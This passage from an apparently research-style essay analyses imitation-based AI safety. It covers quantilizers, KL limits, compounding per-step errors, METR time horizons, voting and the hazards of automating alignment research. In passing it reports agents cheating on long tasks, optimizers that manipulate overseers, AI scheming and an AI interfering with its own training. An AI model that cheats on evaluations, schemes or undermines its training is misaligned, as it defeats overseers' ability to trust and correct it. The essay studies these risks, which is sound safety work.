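Another objection is that staying close to human behavior gives up too much capability. People can often recognize a good result without knowing how to reach it. They would reward a program for winning at chess or curing malaria even if it took steps no person would think of. Cohen and colleagues concede that their approach may limit what a superhuman system can do, and they aim for performance that is decently superhuman but not catastrophic. The objection is a good reason to look for other safeguards, but it does not make the existing KL penalty safer.

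Critics can also point out that the theorem concerns an idealized learner. The researchers reply that this learner represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry people who are building more careful learners. This warning is fair, but it is not an estimate of how much probability a real network assigns to strange behavior.

### Quantilizers

Taylor (2016) studied quantilization, a closely related way to limit optimization. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by a score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the imitator's probability, and picks one at random from that share. With q at 1 percent, it acts as the imitator would in the top-scoring 1 percent of its attempts.

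Selection divides the probability of each action that stays in by q and reduces the rest to zero. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the imitator

This is the cap on likelihood ratios from the discussion of rare situations, with c equal to 1/q. If the imitator causes a disaster with a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent causes it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the imitator is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats alone would let a policy cause the same disaster with a probability of about 38 percent, because the policy can use all of the allowed divergence to make that one event more likely.

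The quantilizer has to choose among whole plans, because the effects of selecting separately at each step multiply. Keeping the better half of the actions at one step can double an outcome's probability, so doing this at each of ten steps can make the outcome 1,024 times as likely.

The bound is relative to the imitator, so it lets the quantilizer multiply the imitator's bias as well. Suppose a careful human bookkeeper never overpays, but her imitator overpays by $100 on one invoice in 1,000, an average of ten cents per invoice. If the score favors large payments, all of these errors end up in the top 1 percent. The quantilizer then overpays on one invoice in ten, an average of $10 per invoice, whereas with a perfect imitator it would never overpay.

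A systematic error unrelated to the score does not grow in this way. If overpayments are as common among high-scoring actions as among others, the quantilizer overpays on one invoice in 1,000, as the imitator does.

### X and only X

Yudkowsky had described a related problem in the critique MIRI published of Christiano's approach. He imagined engineers who want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether a program solves cubes and in how many moves, and can train a system to do well on that test. But the resulting program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals.

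The engineers want a program optimized for solving cubes and nothing else. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem, where X is the property that is easy to test. No simple test can show that a program has no hidden side effects. A team that ignores side effects can train on X and finish before a careful team, which has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky thought such difficulties could easily add two years to a project.

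Exact imitation would avoid the problem. If the imitation is inexact, the danger depends on how engineers use it. Suppose one in a million of the imitator's programs contains a hidden transmitter. If the transmitter doesn't affect how many moves a program needs to solve a cube, choosing the best of 10,000 programs leaves the risk at one in a million. If the program uses the transmitter to get help from another computer and needs fewer moves as a result, choosing the best of 10,000 raises the risk to about 1 percent.

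Christiano described the cause a little differently, writing that reinforcement learning optimizes an agent only for X but can produce one that pursues some other goal Y, and whose actions then serve both X and Y. To address this, he proposed the two defenses described earlier, informed oversight and techniques for worst-case performance.

He suggested that the weaker agent could share part of its network with a second system that generates explanations, to give the overseer insight into the agent's reasoning. One option for worst-case performance was to understand the agent's internal workings well enough to see why it won't do harm. He thought both defenses were hard problems but saw no reason to be very pessimistic about either.

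Oversight has to improve as the search grows. In the bookkeeping example, suppose an overseer catches 99 percent of the drafts that count a loan as income. The risk from choosing the best of 10,000 drafts then falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent. But if the company searches a million drafts, the risk returns to 63 percent, and any such error in the chosen draft is one the overseer can't detect.

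### Sampling and searching

An imitator that is safe to sample from can be dangerous if we search its outputs for the one that scores highest. The table shows what happens when the imitator has a one-in-a-million probability of following a harmful course of action and the score ranks that course above all others.

| Use of the imitator | Probability of the harmful course |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 1 in a million |
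| Quantilizer with q at 1 percent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best of 10,000 samples | 1 percent |
| Reinforcement learning within 10 nats | Up to 76 percent |
| Reinforcement learning within 20 nats | Up to 100 percent |

Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitation is about the use in the first row, where it may be enough for the imitator's harmful errors to be rare. In the other uses, harmful errors have to be rare relative to the strength of the search, and a probability of one in a million gives no protection against a search of 20 nats. Developers also have a strong incentive to search, because it usually improves results on the measure they can see. Even picking the best of several drafts is a mild search.

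Optimization can also start inside the imitation. Yudkowsky considered a large network of imitated people who, in effect, run a smarter optimizer that tries to win their approval. He expected the optimizer to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can run a harmful optimization, and said his approach works only if the group can become more capable without doing so. Better imitation would not remove this risk, because the real people might build the same optimizer.

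## Long tasks with a fixed error rate per step

Suppose an imitator goes wrong at each step with probability ε, whatever has happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It gets through the first step with probability 1 − ε, through the first two with probability (1 − ε)², and through all H steps with probability

success = (1 − ε)^H

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the imitator has a 50 percent chance of completing 693 steps, an 80 percent chance of completing 223, and a 99 percent chance of completing 10. An error rate ten times lower makes each length about ten times greater. But if an error floor keeps the rate above zero, some tasks will always be too long for the imitator to complete reliably.

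Divergence accumulates in a similar way. The KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator over a whole task is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, in the situations the demonstrator meets. If misspecification keeps the average at κ nats per step or more, then

divergence over the task ≥ Hκ

The imitator says yes 66.7 percent of the time and the human 60 percent, a divergence of about 0.0097 nats per answer. Over 1,000 answers this adds up to 9.7 nats, and more recordings won't reduce it. For Cohen and colleagues' querying imitator, total divergence grows more slowly than the length of the run, but only because its error per step can shrink toward zero under realizability.

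The two calculations agree for a demonstrator who never acts randomly. An imitator that always gives the right action a probability of 99.9 percent has a divergence of about 0.001 nats per step, or 0.693 nats over 693 steps, so its chance of getting every step right is e^(−0.693), or 50 percent. If the demonstrator's actions vary, a large total divergence does not necessarily mean failure. The yes-or-no imitator accumulates 9.7 nats over 1,000 answers, which is enough to tell it easily from the human, but its extra yeses may do no harm.

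### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the exponential formula to argue against language models. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He concluded that these models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land, he repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025.

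Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model's training data might instead pull it back toward the truth. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses the interview in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

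A model can complete much longer tasks if it recovers from its errors. If it repairs 90 percent of them before they matter, an error rate of 0.1 percent becomes an effective rate of 0.01 percent, and the model has an even chance of completing about 6,900 steps instead of 693. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes recent progress on long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. But with a fixed rate of recovery, the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, only more slowly.

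LeCun's formula also doesn't specify how large e is. A model that gets half of its 10,000-token answers right has an e of about 0.007 percent, and better training might reduce that further. If an imitator has an error floor, training can't reduce its e below that floor, so the argument is stronger against such an imitator than against language models in general.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Kwa and colleagues work at METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents complete long tasks, mostly in software. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons are the task lengths at which it succeeds 50 and 80 percent of the time. The results are only indirect evidence about imitators, because the leading agents have had reinforcement learning and METR scores whether they complete the task, not whether they act as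 a person would.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under this model, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is its half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, any of which can end the attempt, and that agents may be poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

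A constant rate implies that

80 percent horizon = (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) × 50 percent horizon ≈ 0.32 × 50 percent horizon

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so a fixed error rate predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, close enough given the noise in the data. The fixed-rate model fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. People may be better at repairing mistakes, though Ord noted that mixing people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

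A constant error rate predicts much too long an 80 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that, on METR's original set of tasks, the model's 50 percent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes. With a constant error rate, the 80 percent horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

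METR has since enlarged the set of tasks and corrected a statistical mistake. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The third column below shows the values expected under a constant failure rate.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | Predicted 80 percent horizon | METR's 80 percent horizon, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes (21–105) |
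| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

All six of METR's estimates are lower than predicted, but for four of the models the prediction falls within the estimate's interval. The six results are not fully independent, because the models attempted largely the same tasks. METR also calculates both horizons from a single fitted curve, so the 80 percent figure is not a separate measurement.

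The longest horizons are the least certain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, a warning that applies to Mythos Preview. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) added that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

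The newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds models weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

### Why the failure rate seems to fall

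Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

success at length t = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, and around 0.6 for most of them. For people, the estimate was about 0.37. With k at 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon, which is closer to most of the ratios in the table than the 0.32 given by a constant rate.

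But the failure rate can seem to fall even if it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with the agent having a half-life of 30 minutes on them, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. Across all tasks, the 50 percent horizon is about 97 minutes and the 80 percent horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The agent fails most of the hard tasks within the first hour or so. Its successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from easy ones, so the overall failure rate seems to decline with task length. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

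Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR fits can't show that the failure rate declines within tasks, because tasks of uneven difficulty can produce the same curve. Repeated runs provide more information. If an agent fails at a constant rate, its chance of succeeding in both of two attempts at a task should equal its chance of succeeding once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, the agent should be more likely to succeed at the longer task than in both attempts at the shorter one.

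Zhao found no model whose repeated runs clearly showed a falling rate. For five leading models in METR's older data, the runs pointed toward a rising one. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. A rising rate might mean that one error makes later errors more likely, or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. The analysis also assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulties per minute, which the data can't confirm.

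Human minutes may be a poor stand-in for steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested this more directly in 10,664 runs by language model agents on tasks of varying length. The exponential curve fitted better than a straight line or a threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply. The paper did not test a curve with a gradually falling failure rate. It warns that success at one length is almost no help in predicting success 20 steps later, but this applies only to the combinations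 where success dropped sharply. Under an exponential curve, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time over 20 steps should succeed 81 percent of the time over 40.

A constant rate therefore looks like a reasonable first approximation when all the steps are of one kind, but it predicts performance poorly at very high reliability across mixed tasks. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, a constant rate gives a 99 percent horizon of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives about 37 seconds. METR does not report 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

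### The same tasks fail again

METR's repeated runs show that many of the failures are systematic. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50 percent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. If its failure rate were constant and the tasks were equally difficult, it would have had a 40 to 63 percent chance of success on each one. METR normally runs each task six times, so all six results would be the same on only 3 to 7 percent of tasks, but GPT-5's were the same on about two-thirds.

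The pattern extends beyond one model. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous. If the runs had been independent, about 60 percent would have been.

If GPT-5 solved the mixed third about half the time, two-thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved. Retrying those tasks doesn't help, so an engineer can't work out how much repeated attempts would help from an agent's success rate over many tasks alone.

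### What voting can correct

Suppose three copies of an imitator each perform a step, and the system acts on the majority answer. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and independent errors, the majority is wrong with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 0.0003 percent

If a tenth of each copy's errors have a cause that affects all three, the copies err together on 0.01 percent of steps, and the vote can't correct those errors.

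| System | Error rate per step | Steps at 99 percent success | Steps at 50 percent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.1 percent | 10 | 693 |
| Three copies, independent errors | 0.0003 percent | 3,350 | 231,000 |
| Three copies, a tenth of errors shared | 0.01 percent | 98 | 6,800 |
| Any number of copies, a tenth of errors shared | At least 0.01 percent | At most 100 | At most 6,900 |

Voting cuts the imitator's error rate by a factor of more than 300 if errors are independent, but only by a factor of ten if a tenth of them are shared, and further copies then add almost nothing. The shared fraction may be higher than a tenth. The GPT-5 results suggest two-thirds for whole tasks, and at that level no number of votes would get the error rate below 0.067 percent. The fraction may differ for individual steps, so 0.067 percent is not an estimate for them.

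Voting also changes behavior that the imitator had copied correctly. If a human says yes 60 percent of the time and three perfect imitators vote independently, the majority says yes 65 percent of the time. The effect on rare actions is proportionally much larger. In Yudkowsky's example of the missing objection, the human objects in 1 percent of rounds. A majority of the three imitators objects in only 0.03 percent, and the chance of at least one objection in 100 rounds falls from 63 percent to 3 percent. Engineers can avoid this by letting any one imitator stop the work. The system would then stop in about 3 percent of rounds, which takes some human time but preserves the objection.

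Christiano called building a dependable group out of less dependable members "reliability amplification". He imagined that a copy of himself might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. He wanted a group that would go wrong on only one day in a billion, and thought this was probably possible because two members of a large group would rarely go wrong at once.

Christiano's reasoning requires the failures to be largely independent. If three copies vote and each fails on one day in a million, at most one failure in a thousand can have a shared cause if the group is to fail no more than one day in a billion. He recognized that some failures come from the situation rather than chance. For example, every copy that reads a persuasive but harmful argument might accept it.

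### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) reports that language models with error correction completed a task of more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. Without correction, an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent per move would make about 1,049 mistakes on average, and its chance of making none would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

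The researchers combined three methods:

1. They split the task into single moves and gave each agent one move to make.
2. At each move, they collected answers until one was ahead of the others by a set number of votes.
3. They discarded any response that showed warning signs of an error before counting it.

The system completed more than a million steps with no errors.

The voting rule is powerful because each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the reliability. Let m be the lead. If each vote is independent and there is only one possible wrong answer, the wrong answer wins with probability

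1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)^m)

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a lead of two votes leaves about one expected mistake in the 20-disk puzzle, and a lead of three leaves about 0.001. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few votes per step.

If the wrong answer is more popular than the right one, more voting makes this systematic error more certain. Suppose the agents choose the wrong move 60 percent of the time in some position. By the same formula, the wrong move wins 77 percent of the time if a move needs a lead of three votes to win, and 98 percent of the time if it needs a lead of ten.

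The Towers of Hanoi suited the method because a simple rule determines each move, so the steps are similar and none requires new insight. The next agent needs only the positions of the disks and the last move. Agents that agree give identical answers, so their votes are easy to count. The result implies that few if any of the million steps had a wrong answer that most agents would choose. An imitator asked to judge whether a research plan is sound has none of these advantages.

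Splitting a task so finely also has a drawback, since an agent that sees only the current state can't tell how the task got there. *LEAD* (2026) tests a similar step-by-step method on the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping puzzles. The method passes each agent only the current state, which prevents mistakes in earlier text from causing new ones. But if an early agent passes on a wrong state, later agents can follow the rules perfectly and still reach the wrong result. The paper is largely about this problem, which it calls the "no-recovery bottleneck".

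### Failure and harm

The exponential model assumes that every wrong step ruins the task, but many do no lasting damage.

Suppose a project has 10,000 steps, 20 of which are irreversible decisions, and an imitator goes wrong at 0.1 percent of steps of either kind. Without correction, its chance of completing the project flawlessly is about 1 in 22,000. But its chance of making a harmful error at one of the irreversible decisions is

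1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 percent

A project of a million steps would have the same 2 percent risk if it had the same 20 irreversible decisions and the imitator made errors in them at the same rate. The imitator would almost always make some errors during the project, but it would usually do no serious harm.

That last condition is hard to meet, because imitators tend to do worse in rare situations. An error rate of 1 percent at the irreversible decisions raises the risk to 18 percent. Errors in ordinary steps can also raise the risk, because a wrong figure from an early step may later determine a large payment.

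A 2 percent risk per project is also too high when the harm is severe, especially if people use the imitator often. Over 1,000 such projects, it would amount to about 20 harmful errors. The remedy is to concentrate protection on the irreversible decisions. A reviewer who catches 99 percent of the wrong ones reduces the risk to 0.02 percent per project, and needs to check only 20 decisions instead of 10,000 steps.

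METR's horizons measure success, so they can't show how dangerous an agent's failures are. A failure may leave nothing worse than a program that doesn't work, while an apparent success may be the result of cheating. Metavert reports that METR judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. An imitator that cheated where its human would not could therefore appear more reliable even though it was imitating that human less accurately.

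### When a fixed floor permits safe long tasks

Let N be the largest number of irreversible decisions in a task, ε the imitator's highest error rate at any of them, and r the largest share of those errors that gets past the checks. Then

chance of harm from these decisions ≤ N × ε × r

This holds even if the errors are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. An imitator with an error floor can therefore do long tasks safely under these conditions:

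- The number of irreversible decisions stays small as tasks get longer, or the checks improve fast enough to compensate.
- The error rate is low at those decisions in particular, in the situations that the imitator actually reaches, including those that follow from its own mistakes.
- The checks catch errors that the imitator makes systematically. A second copy of the imitator may not, since it could have the same blind spot.
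- People or programs find and reverse the ordinary errors before their combined effect becomes irreversible.
- The remaining risk is tolerable when multiplied by the number of tasks that all copies of the imitator will perform.

The fourth condition can be met if the work is easy to check. Suppose an imitator with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step performs a task of 100,000 reversible steps, and its work is tested after every 100. About 90 percent of these blocks will be flawless. If the test catches every flawed block and the imitator redoes it, the whole task takes only about 11 percent more work. Without the test, the imitator would almost certainly make at least one error during the task.

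A slightly worse test gives a much worse result. If the test misses 1 percent of flawed blocks, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one undetected error remains at the end. For that chance to fall to 1 percent, the test can miss only about one flawed block in 10,000.

Redoing a block also helps only if the error doesn't recur. If the imitator always gets a step in the block wrong, a good test will reject every attempt. The project can then stop and wait for a person, which is safe but leaves the work unfinished. If the test misses the same error, it accepts the block the first time. A program can test disk moves and many kinds of software without missing the errors the imitator misses, but much research has no comparable test.

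## Extended research by imitated researchers

Some people hope to automate AI safety research, a long task with few dependable tests. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examines the idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Making very capable AI safe may take a lot of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. In one version of the plan, developers would train a system to imitate the output of a top researcher, whom Carlsmith calls Bob, until it worked as well and as safely as Bob. They could then run many fast copies for the equivalent of months or years.

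Researchers judge a colleague's work partly by what they know about her, for example that she is honestly trying to get it right. Carlsmith notes that this kind of evidence is harder to get for an AI. Imitation is attractive because a faithful imitation of the colleague would deserve the same trust, even on questions where nobody can check the answer. But on those questions, it is also hard to check whether the imitation is faithful.

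Carlsmith calls it "a very open question" whether this would work, in part because developers can't train on Bob's thoughts and may not have enough of his writing. If Bob drops some ideas because of doubts he never writes down, an imitator may have no way to learn which ones to drop.

### Why research is a hard case

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new AI is honest. In the first week, an imitated researcher decides that a certain set of questions measures honesty, and over the next year its copies run 200 experiments with those questions. If the questions don't measure honesty, the copies can carry out all 200 experiments perfectly and learn nothing about it. A supplier who is paid the wrong amount because of a bookkeeping error will probably complain, but an early research conclusion can serve as a premise for years before anyone has a reason to doubt it.

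Checks are also hard to find. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct checks and safe ones. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while a petri dish test is safe but may not predict how patients will respond. A company that wants more profitable AI can move gradually toward direct tests, because a failure only costs it money. But the most direct test of whether a superintelligent AI is safe is to deploy it, and the people running that test might not survive if it fails.

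A long task can be safe despite an error floor if it contains few irreversible decisions and good checks protect them. A year of safety research might contain only one such decision, whether to deploy the new AI. But errors from the whole year can affect that decision, and it is the one people are least able to check.

### Bowkis and colleagues' argument

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers assess the next. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They assume that the agents doing the research are not "scheming", which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument runs as follows:

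1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI is not scheming. To justify deployment, the estimate has to show a low risk and also be accurate.
2. Producing it involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One is deciding how much a safe, indirect test reveals about the property that matters. Another is combining findings whose errors are related.
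3. People will make systematic errors on these tasks that reviewers don't notice, and so will agents trained on human judgments.
4. Such errors will probably be harder to notice in AI research than in human research.
5. In most fields, later work exposes errors of this kind. In this one, developers may deploy a dangerous AI before that happens.
6. The agents therefore have to do these tasks reliably the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to. Human approval is not a reliable training signal for such tasks. Researchers could instead train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or break hard judgments into easier ones, but both approaches have unsolved problems.

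Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers could end up with a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI tried to deceive them. They don't estimate how likely this is.

The fourth premise is that automation makes the danger worse. Human researchers could also produce a wrong assessment and act on it, so the danger would exist without automation. Someone who rejects the fourth premise can therefore still accept that mistakes in safety research are dangerous, but has less reason to prefer human researchers to imitations of them.

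### Do the reasons apply to a pure imitator?

Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons for the fourth premise. They are writing about agents trained partly on human feedback, so each reason has to be assessed separately for a system that only imitates humans.

**Selection for mistakes that reviewers miss.** Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 90. If training removes 81 of those 90 and none of the other ten, 19 errors remain, and reviewers would miss ten of them. The number of hidden errors hasn't changed, but reviewers who find nine errors instead of 90 may trust the work far more than they should. If approval also rewards errors that make results look better, the number of hidden errors will rise.

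Behavior cloning doesn't apply this pressure, because it rewards matching the human rather than pleasing a reviewer. Some of the pressure can still reach an imitator through its training data. Published papers have already passed review, so the errors left in them are mostly ones that reviewers missed. Training on drafts, notes and corrections as well would teach the imitator more about how researchers find mistakes. Any search over an imitator's outputs, such as choosing the most impressive of many imitated papers, would also bring the pressure back.

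**Unfamiliar kinds of mistake.** This reason applies fully to an imitator, because its errors are by definition departures from what the human would do. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether an AI is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal to the AI that it is being tested, and a human researcher would be unlikely to choose it. If an imitator chose such a name for only one file in 1,000, training would hardly penalize it, but that one file could ruin a test. A reviewer used to human mistakes might not think to check the file names.

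**Arguments that humans can't evaluate.** Bowkis and colleagues worry that the solution for a superintelligent AI may rest on concepts that people can't follow. A good imitation of Bob is unlikely to write an argument that Bob couldn't follow, so this reason mostly concerns systems trained to exceed human ability. But if 1,000 copies of an imitator each write ten pages a day, no human reviewer can keep up with the 10,000 pages, even if every page is clear. Bowkis and colleagues list the volume of research as a separate, fifth reason in their introduction, and it applies to imitators.

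**Shared weights and data.** Copies of one imitator have the same blind spots, so this reason also applies fully, and it would even if the imitation were perfect. A thousand perfect copies of Bob would share all of Bob's mistakes, which a thousand different researchers would not. Developers could imitate many different people instead, but a single model may make the imitations too similar, as happened with Peng and colleagues' digital twins.

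Pure imitation therefore removes most of the selection for hidden errors and most of the incomprehensible arguments. It does not reduce unfamiliar mistakes or shared ones, and shared mistakes do the most damage when researchers combine their findings.

### Ten findings that share a mistake

Suppose that each of ten findings favors safety by 3 to 1, meaning that the result is three times as likely if the new AI is safe as if it is not. If the findings are independent, the combined odds come from multiplying the ten ratios:

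3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

An assessor who began with even odds would now put the probability that the AI is unsafe at about 0.002 percent. But suppose all ten findings rest on one judgment, such as the decision that certain questions measure honesty. If that judgment is wrong, the findings provide no evidence of safety. Even if it is right, they count as a single finding and favor safety by at most 3 to 1, which leaves at least a 25 percent probability that the AI is unsafe.

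Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that may all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If an assessor treats the papers as independent, the assessment can be badly wrong even when each paper is correct, given its stated uncertainty.

In practice, an assessor won't know whether the findings share a mistake. Let m be the probability that they do, and suppose that a shared mistake makes every finding favor safety whatever the truth. Without the mistake, each finding favors safety with a probability of 0.9 if the AI is safe and 0.3 if it is not. After ten favorable findings, the odds in favor of safety are

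[(1 − m) × 0.9¹⁰ + m] / [(1 − m) × 0.3¹⁰ + m]

| Probability of a shared mistake | Odds in favor of safety | Probability that the AI is unsafe, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 347 to 1 | 0.3 percent |
| 1 percent | 35 to 1 | 2.7 percent |
| 10 percent | 4 to 1 | 19 percent |

Even a 1 percent chance of a shared mistake removes almost all of the apparent certainty, and more findings of the same kind don't restore it. With that chance, 30 favorable findings out of 30 give odds of only about 5 to 1, lower than the odds from 10 out of 10. Sound tests of a safe AI would produce about three unfavorable results in 30, so a perfect record suggests that something is wrong with the tests.

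Giving AI research less weight because it is known to be unreliable helps only if people discount the whole body of evidence. The main harm might then be slower progress. Discounting each finding separately is not enough, because imitated researchers can produce findings faster than the discount can offset them. If an assessor treats each 3 to 1 finding as 1.5 to 1, ten findings still multiply to about 58 to 1. Even at 1.1 to 1 each, 100 findings multiply to almost 14,000 to 1.

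Shared assumptions can also be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be related even if no two of them are. For example, if you toss two coins, you can record how each one lands and whether they match. Knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing two gives you the third. An assessor who compares papers only in pairs would miss a connection like this. Relationships can also change suddenly. If a new AI learns to interfere with its own training, every paper based on the assumption that it couldn't fails at once.

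### Automated research with a scoreboard

The most encouraging evidence about automated safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known problems to fix in small language models, including deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to retrain the model to raise its score on three to five benchmarks. A separate program scored their attempts and kept one more benchmark hidden from them.

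The top-ranked method improved the score on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. That comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

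Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks could score them, which avoids the errors of judgment that worry Bowkis and colleagues. The study shows that agents can make progress when they have a good benchmark, but it doesn't test whether they can judge what a score means. Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

The study also contains signs of shared error. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues attribute such agreement to the dominant literature on each problem. On two other problems, the agents switched approaches once another scored better. Agents can therefore abandon a shared approach when a benchmark shows a better one, but much safety research has no such benchmark.

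Another shared error could easily have gone unnoticed by someone who read the ten winning methods' results separately. Each method had to pass a check that it hadn't damaged the model's general abilities, and all ten passed. Yet the models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The test was too small to rule out chance for any single drop. Chance is a much less likely explanation for ten drops out of ten, although the tests all used the same 200 prompts.

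The checks were not fully independent of the researchers either. The agents ran on one Claude model, and another Claude model conducted the behavioral audits and judged the results. That check could have missed a problem if both models had the same blind spot, but benchmarks that scored answers by fixed rules did not have this weakness.

### Automated research without one

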